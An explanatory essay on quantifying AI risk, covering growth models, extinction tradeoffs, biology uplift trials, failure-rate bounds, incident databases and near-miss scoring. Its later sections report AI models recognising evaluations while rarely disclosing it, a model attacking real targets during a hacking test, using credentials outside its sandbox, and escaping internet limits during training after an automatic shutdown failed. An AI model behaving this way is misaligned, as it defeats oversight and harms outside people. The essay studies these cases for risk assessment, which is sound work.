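Unlimited AI on half of all tasks only triples output, but the gains become very large as AI takes over the last human tasks. Output grows faster in GATE than in the table because capital grows too.

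An imaginary planner divides output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital to maximize a typical household's wellbeing from consumption over time. The planner normally knows in advance how automation will unfold.

### Default results and the inputs behind them

With the model's default settings, the planner immediately puts about a fifth of world output into AI. Growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report an ideal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025 alone and growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider "extremely unlikely". The investment looks worthwhile in the model because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and the planner expects AI to take over all their work.

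Potlogea and Ho focused more on how little automation is needed to speed up growth. In their model, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI does 30% of tasks. They then added three obstacles: researchers capture only part of the value of their discoveries, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers can't change tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI did 40% of tasks. This is reasonable evidence that Baumol effects alone don't rule out very fast growth, at least if more computing power increases automation at the assumed rate.

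That rate is one of the unknowns. According to Epoch AI, the inputs that matter most are the compute needed for full automation, the point at which automation takes off, and how much research improves hardware and software. Epoch AI takes its figure for full automation from a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra, based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and gives it a range of 10^33 to 10^41 operations. With the other defaults unchanged, a system built using 10^31 operations could do roughly 55% of tasks at the low end of that range, 17% at the default and only the original 10% at the high end.

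The limit on software efficiency is just as uncertain. The documentation gives a default of 10,000 times the 2025 level and an allowed range of 100 to a trillion times. The technical paper gives the limit as 10,000 in a table and 100,000 in the text. Pindyck's complaint about modellers' freedom therefore applies to GATE at least as strongly as to DICE, although Epoch AI publishes its ranges, lets anyone change the inputs and warns against treating the outputs as precise predictions.

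### GATE's projections against 2025 and 2026

Actual investment has been far lower than the planner's. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), reported that the four companies' capital spending would rise 77% that year to $725 billion, which implies about $410 billion in 2025. That is less than 0.4% of world output, and GATE's $25 trillion is about 60 times as much. The companies' figure leaves out other investors but includes warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI, so a more careful count would hardly change the comparison.

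World growth was also close to its usual 3% in 2025. The 23% forecast is for 2027, so nobody can check it yet, but growth would have to increase about sevenfold in two years for it to be right.

Epoch AI expects the planner's initial investment to differ from actual investment, because the planner does what is best for the household rather than what companies do. The gap could mean that the world invests too little in AI or that the model leaves out something investors know about. Potlogea and Ho say they can't identify the main cause. Letting researchers capture less of the value barely changed the planner's investment in 2025, and adding investors' doubts only cut it from 24% of world output to about 15%.

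They take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little. I find it better evidence that GATE is missing something, because Epoch AI lists several plausible omissions. The model leaves out shortages of training data, the need for robots to do physical work, and competition between companies. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* also lists calibrating the model with real-world data as future work.

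The forecast has been more accurate about the direction of spending than about its level. If spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would pass 10% of world output in about five years. Few investors would expect such growth to last that long, but if it did, GATE's boom would arrive several years late.

### A climate model without the damage

GATE has no counterpart to the damage function. The planner's objective depends only on consumption, which AI can reduce only by using money that people could have spent on something else. The optional setting for side effects covers only beneficial ones, such as discoveries that help other companies. The model also limits computing power based on how much heat the Earth can shed, but this only restricts how much AI the planner can run and doesn't represent any harm to people.

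GATE users can study policy by capping the size of training runs or taxing chips, and the model will calculate how much growth is lost. It can't calculate any benefit from avoiding an accident, so almost any effective restriction will look like a mistake. Emission cuts would look like a mistake in DICE too if its climate damage were set to zero.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, raised this problem. He pointed to dangers such as losing control of weapons, biological hazards and political instability, none of which AI companies fully pay for. Because these dangers count against the benefits of shared discoveries, he doubted that the world is clearly doing too little AI research. Potlogea and Ho also concede that their case for more investment must be weighed against the harm.

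Adding a damage function would be hard to justify, although it would be easy to program. Temperature works fairly well as a single measure of climate damage, but damage from AI might depend on compute, the share of tasks automated, or who has access to the systems. The records of AI accidents are too sparse to determine which.

### Adoption and extinction in economic models

Some economists have included harm in simpler models. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology that raises productivity in many industries but may cause a disaster. If it does, some industries that have adopted it can't switch back, so adopting it slowly limits the damage.

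Waiting also provides information. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8%. The best policy is usually to start slowly and speed up. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly, whereas GATE's planner would do the opposite.

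The right policy in this model depends on how large the damage would be. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to work out how to estimate that damage before a disaster.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones considers the most extreme damage AI could do, human extinction. In his simplest example, using AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of extinction. Society chooses how many years to use AI before stopping for good.

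In Jones's model, one more year of AI brings 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of losing everything. The extra year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 years' consumption. Jones starts from a value of about 6 years' consumption, based on how much Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. This value rises as people get richer, because extra consumption, such as a fourth car, matters less to them, while an extra year of life matters as much as before.

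How fast the value of a year of life rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If γ is 2, the value of a year of life plus 1 is proportional to consumption. That sum has to rise from 7 to 11, so society stops when it is 57% richer. Reaching that point takes 4.5 years, with a 4.4% chance of extinction along the way. The other rows are calculated the same way.

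| γ | Years of AI | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.45 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 8.4% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |

The second row uses GATE's default for γ. A planner with GATE's consumption preferences and Jones's extinction risk would stop after about nine years.

The 10% and the 1% are better read as assumptions than as estimates. The table is more useful for showing that people who agree completely about AI's benefits and dangers could still disagree about whether to use it for two years or forty. For someone with γ at 2, even unlimited wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. If AI also cured diseases, society would accept much more danger, because it would be weighing lives saved against lives at risk.

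### Weitzman and fat tails

Jones assumes one disaster with a known probability. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, worried more about how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse. The invented figures below compare two cases.

| Loss | Annual chance, thin tail | Average annual loss | Annual chance, fat tail | Average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | 10% | €100 million | 10% | €100 million |
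| €10 billion | 0.1% | €10 million | 2% | €200 million |
| €100 billion | 0.001% | €1 million | 0.4% | €400 million |
| €1 trillion | 0.00001% | €0.1 million | 0.08% | €800 million |

An analyst who ignored losses above €1 billion would miss a tenth of the average loss with the thin tail and more than nine-tenths with the fat tail. With the fat tail, each further row would add twice as much as the last, so the average depends mostly on where the analyst stops counting.

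In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman argued that climate damage has a fat tail because nobody has enough data to rule out extreme warming. According to Pindyck, the studies that the IPCC surveyed in 2007 implied roughly a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 7°C of warming. The IPCC has since narrowed the range. DICE's formula gives a loss of only 17% at 7°C, though that is well outside the temperatures that Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated it for. Economists usually assume that losing consumption hurts more as people get closer to having nothing. Weitzman showed that this assumption, combined with a fat tail, can make the expected harm infinite, so that society should give up almost anything to reduce it.

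Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the infinite result holds only under special conditions, including that people regard even a minute chance of losing all consumption as infinitely bad. People don't treat the risk of an asteroid strike that way, for example. Pindyck argued the same year that if the harm from a catastrophe has an upper limit, fat tails don't necessarily justify spending more than thin ones.

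I think these replies refute the infinite result but not Weitzman's practical point. Somebody has to choose the maximum, and the answer may depend more on that choice than on anything economists can measure. Jones makes this choice openly by valuing a year of life at six years' consumption, so his table contains finite numbers.

GATE avoids the problem only by leaving out disasters. Even its uncertainty setting concerns how much work AI will be able to do, and in the simulation AI always reaches the highest level that investors thought possible. Averaging over many runs would therefore not add a tail of bad outcomes.

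If modellers did add one, the average could still mislead. Suppose AI has a 94% chance of making everyone 50% richer and a 6% chance of killing everyone. Average output would rise by 41%, but someone with Jones's value of life and γ at 2 would reject the gamble, because they would accept at most a 5.3% chance of extinction for a 50% gain.

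## Test results, incidents and trials as evidence

The 6% chance of extinction in that gamble is invented, and most of the probabilities in AI risk models are judgments. Measurements from tests, trials and incident records could replace some of those judgments. In a September 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues sort the available evidence into experiments, historical records and expert estimates. They would like modellers to combine all three, but say that how to weigh them against each other is an open problem. Expert estimates can't simply fill the gaps in the other two, because experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to start from.

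Different evidence suits different parts of an assessment.

| Evidence | What it can help estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Whether a model has a skill that an attack needs | Whether anyone would use the skill, and with what result |
| Uplift trials | How much a model improves people's chance of completing a step | Steps outside the trial, and later models |
| Incident records | Which harms already happen, and how | Harms that nobody noticed or reported |
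| Near misses | How well safeguards work when something goes wrong | Dangers that give no warning |
| Usage data | How many people try something, and how often | People who run downloaded models themselves |

### What benchmarks can rule out

Jackson and colleagues treat a benchmark score as a sign that a capability exists, not as a measure of how likely or harmful its use would be. Their workshop participants worried that models reach the maximum score, that developers can game the tests or leave out bad results, and that companies report scores in too many different ways to compare. They wanted a standard reporting format and benchmarks designed for particular risk scenarios. Without such a benchmark for phishing, SaferAI estimated the danger using software flaws. METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, so they are similarly limited as evidence about dangers outside software.

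A low score can be more informative than a high one. If a model can't answer questions any virologist could, it probably can't guide a novice through a virology experiment, provided the testers tried hard to get good answers. Until recently, companies could use such results to help rule out risks, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the people who ran a biology trial. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A score that high doesn't rule out the danger or establish it, because answering a question about an experiment is different from getting a beginner to carry it out.

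### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift trial measures that difference directly. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A statistician from outside the team randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their usual safety filters.

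Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and nobody taught them how to do them. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main question, which the team registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that researchers use to carry genes. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

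Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 300 people in each group.

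The trial is more informative about absolute differences. The same counts suggest that AI changed the success rate by between −10 and +7 percentage points. METR gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find, and these results make an effect that large unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. They also give risk modellers a baseline for how many novices succeed with the internet alone, which experts had disagreed about.

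Some results suggested that AI helped partially. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the team tracked. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but the direction is fairly consistent, and a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

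The participants' behaviour may explain why the benchmarks had suggested that AI would help more. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the models, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The models also often gave wrong answers in the DNA task, and novices would find these hard to notice.

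*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had an expert comparison. The two results are compatible, and an assessor could use Zhang's for the planning steps in a scenario and the Boston trial's for the laboratory steps. The assessor shouldn't put 4.16 directly into a risk model, though, because accuracy on set problems doesn't measure the chance of completing a real step.

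Even an accurate measure of uplift can differ from the change in overall risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. In the simplest model, a fivefold uplift would double the risk if a quarter of it came from people like those in the trial (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2) and the rest came from routes that novice skill doesn't affect, such as accidents in professional laboratories.

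### Why a mid-2025 result doesn't settle today's risk

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. By December 2026, the models that most participants had used were more than a year old. METR's doubling time of 131 days would imply that time horizons on software tasks had grown about twelvefold since the last session. The models' help with laboratory work may not have improved as quickly, since the obstacle may be novices' manual skill, but the trial can't rule out that it did.

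GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that carry out some biological design work themselves, where earlier models could only explain the steps. The paper also forecasts that agents will let experts test far more designs than before. Trials of beginners don't measure this added risk from experts, and METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

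Other differences could make the trial overstate the real-world risk. The trial used models without safety filters, while the public versions of current models have them. It also supplied the laboratory and materials that a real novice would have to obtain. An assessor therefore can't just scale up the result to account for AI progress.

METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using cheaper benchmarks for the releases in between. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for leading biology benchmarks, and the main shortage was of people able to organise it. The proposal assumes that a company can strengthen its safeguards if a trial has bad results. A company can do this for a model on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

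### How much a clean test record proves

Trials measure what people do with AI. To measure failures of the AI itself, such as an agent deleting a customer's data, a developer can run the agent many times and count the failures. Suppose there are none in 1,000 test runs. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is about 0.3%, the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. For *n* runs without a failure, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

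Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. At an hour each, those runs add up to about 340 years of running time, though copies can run in parallel. If a few runs fail, even more are needed.

| Failures seen | Upper bound after 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 0.47% | 4.7 million |
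| 2 | 0.63% | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 1.05% | 10.5 million |

Whether a 0.3% failure rate is good enough depends on how serious the failure is and how often the system runs. An agent that does 100,000 tasks a day could fail 300 times a day at that rate. This might be tolerable if the failures are badly formatted spreadsheets, but not if they are deleted databases.

When safeguards fail independently, testing them separately can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the risk of a disaster. If a disaster requires both a filter and a monitor to fail, 3,000 clean runs on each would put each failure rate below about one in 1,000, and multiplying the rates gives one in a million after only 6,000 runs. The rates can't be multiplied this way for safeguards that share weaknesses, such as two built on the same model.

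The calculation also assumes that every failure is detected. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to detect cheating in its tests and describes the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches four in five failures, 1,000 runs with no detected failures support an upper bound of 0.37% on the failure rate, instead of 0.3%.

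Repeating the same tests is a more serious problem. If the 1,000 runs are 20 repetitions of 50 scenarios, and failure depends mostly on the scenario, the developer has learned about only 50 cases. The upper bound on the share of scenarios that cause failures is then 5.8%. Most importantly, the runs have to resemble real use, and they may not if the model behaves differently during tests.

### Models that suspect a test

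UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, those cases are weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise. At worst, only 40 of 1,000 clean runs would be informative, and the upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour would rise from 0.3% to 7.2%.

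That is a pessimistic reading, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. They found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how the choices changed, or even in which direction. The complaint is fair, because an assessor who wants to correct a failure rate needs to know the size of the effect as well as its frequency.

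Testers can't reliably tell from a model's output whether it recognized a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Discarding the runs in which the model mentioned a test would therefore remove very few of them. Its predecessor had identified fewer tests and disclosed its awareness more often.

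Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, although most people worry that they will behave better. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated.

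Such behaviour is hard to dismiss as an artefact of testing, because Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, especially as the original targets were real.

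The rare-event calculation depends on whether the model suspects a test as often in ordinary use as it does during testing. If it also suspected a test in 96% of its real work, the test runs would be more representative, though hardly more reassuring. Developers could find out by taking the same measurements on real tasks, and could then compare failure rates between runs with and without suspicion.

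### Rates that change with each version

A bound also applies only to the model version that was tested. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Two later models did so less often, with rates of 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, as Help Net Security (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. An assessor who applied the old rate to Mythos 5.2 would have estimated more than twelve times the actual rate, and the next change could just as easily be an increase.

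The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little by comparison, because reliably telling the two rates apart would take more than 100,000 scenarios per model.

The cause of the large fall is disputed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice the test. Awareness of being tested shaped Opus 5.5's choices less often than Mythos 5.2's (36% of transcripts against 43%), but the two models had almost the same sandbox rate, so awareness probably isn't the whole explanation. However, the awareness and sandbox figures come from different tests, and two models are a very small sample.

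### What incident databases record

Incident records describe real events, so they avoid the artificiality of tests. Assessors can use them to identify kinds of harm that already occur and scenarios they had not thought of. The records are much less reliable for estimating how often incidents happen.

Some entries in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents don't describe incidents. *Bank of England Stress-Tests AI Risks to UK Financial Stability* classifies the Bank's tests as an AI "hazard". AI wrote the entry's summary and the reasons for the label, and no harm has occurred, according to the summary. Anyone using the monitor to count AI hazards in finance would therefore include these tests, even though they are a precaution.

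Missing entries are probably the larger problem. The workshop participants pointed to selection effects and to developers who publicise successes more readily than failures. Records also seldom show what the AI contributed, and sources differ widely on how much damage an incident did. The number of reports is roughly the number of incidents, times the share noticed, times the share of those disclosed. Suppose 100 incidents happen each year and a company notices half of them. If it starts disclosing 60% of those instead of 20%, the reports rise from 10 to 30 although the number of incidents has not changed.

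In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents involving its agents in its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A company that publishes such reports may look worse than a rival that publishes none, so comparing companies by their number of reported incidents would punish openness.

The share of incidents that people notice depends on how hard they look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity. The search found three incidents but missed a fourth because it overlooked some relevant transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This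 makes it much less likely that Anthropic's records contain many similar undetected cases, but few organisations could search on that scale.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method works on incident lists. If one database has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear in both, the estimated total is 60 × 40/12, or 200, but the two databases together contain only 88. The formula assumes that the lists are independent, but famous incidents tend to appear in both, which makes the estimate too low. It is therefore better used as a warning about missing cases than as a count.

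Usage data can show how many times nothing went wrong, which incident lists leave out. Four incidents in a thousand tasks call for a very different response than four in a billion. Logs of what people ask a model to do can also help estimate the number of attackers and attempts, which SaferAI had to piece together from police and industry figures.

Finding attackers in the logs is difficult because they are rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are malicious, and a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of innocent ones. It flags about 10,090 conversations, of which only 90 are malicious. Human reviewers would have to check a sample before anyone used the count of flagged conversations, and some attackers would still avoid detection by spreading their questions over several accounts.

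### Scoring near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studies events that could have become accidents. It began doing this systematically after the Lewis group criticized the Reactor Safety Study. For each event, analysts enter what went wrong into a risk model of the plant and calculate the chance that the core would have been damaged. An event counts as an accident precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

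The calculation assigns a failure probability of 100% to equipment that failed in the event. Equipment that worked keeps its usual failure probability, so that analysts don't mistake good luck for safety. If a pump fails and the only backup starts, and backups of that type fail one time in 100, the event scores about one in 100.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick. The lining held and no accident followed, but analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that the plant's condition had created about a six in 1,000 chance of core damage.

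Adding up the scores gives an estimate of how often accidents should happen. The first such study, published in 1982, covered events from 1969 to 1979 and estimated one severe accident every 200 to 600 reactor-years. The rate at American reactors has since been far lower. The estimate was a poor forecast partly because the industry made many changes in response to Three Mile Island, which accounted for much of the total.

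AI developers can now study events of this sort. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI bypassed the limits on its internet access during training. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

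An analyst scoring that event by the nuclear method would first have to specify the accident it might have led to, as reactor analysts do with core damage. For an AI model, the accident might be a serious attack on an outside system, or the model copying itself somewhere its developer can't reach, and the same event could score high for one and low for the other. The analyst would then list the remaining safeguards and find a failure rate for each. The automatic shutdown would count as having failed, while the alert would get its usual failure rate even though it worked. Few developers have published such rates.

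The analyst would also need to estimate the chance that the model would have done something worse with the access it had, which has no equivalent for a pump. Suppose, with invented figures, that this chance were 1% and the model had a 10% chance of succeeding before anyone stopped it. The score would be one in 1,000. If the first chance were 10% instead, the score would be one in 100. Either score would count as significant at a reactor, but a tenfold uncertainty makes it hard to rank one AI event against another.

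Developers could narrow the range by replaying the situation many times in a sealed copy and counting the worse outcomes, much as Järviniemi and colleagues did for the July incident. As with other tests, though, the model may recognise that it is being tested.

All of this depends on reports. Jackson and colleagues describe support for a neutral body modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines hesitated to share information directly with their regulator. Workshop participants also suggested legal protection for people who report in good faith. Without it, a company's lawyers may well advise against recording how close an event came to disaster.

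### Backtesting a risk model

Backtesting means giving a risk model only the information available at some past date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. Suppose one model predicts two successful ransomware attacks a year on a region's hospitals, another predicts six, and five happen. If attacks occur independently, five successful attacks are about 4.4 times as likely under the second model, so one year of data is already noticeable evidence for that model.

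Backtesting is nearly useless for catastrophes. If one model puts the annual chance of a disaster at one in 100 and another at one in 1,000, ten years without a disaster are only 1.09 times as likely under the second model. Backtesting therefore has to concentrate on the parts of a risk model that deal with frequent events, such as how many phishing emails get a click, and leave the final multiplication unchecked.

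Jackson and colleagues expect problems with testing models even against frequent events. Differences in how sources estimate damage can make a model look better or worse than it is. Criminals are also adopting AI in ways that outsiders can't see, so figures for crime without AI are disappearing. Modellers can then use recorded losses to test a prediction of total damage, but not of how much AI added to it. The workshop paper concludes that measuring uplift may eventually require trials with recruited participants. Modellers can also unintentionally bias a test by adjusting a model until it fits events they already know about.

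Trials make up for some of this, because they can check one part of a model against a result that nobody knew in advance. Before the Boston results came out, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters expected the AI group's success rate to be 2.25 times the internet group's, and that ratio falls inside the trial's wide interval, so the trial doesn't refute their view of AI's relative effect. But it is strong evidence against the 27% forecast, because a 95% interval for the AI group's success rate reaches only about 13%. A risk model that used 27% for that step would have overstated the success rate about fivefold, and its builders could now correct that figure.
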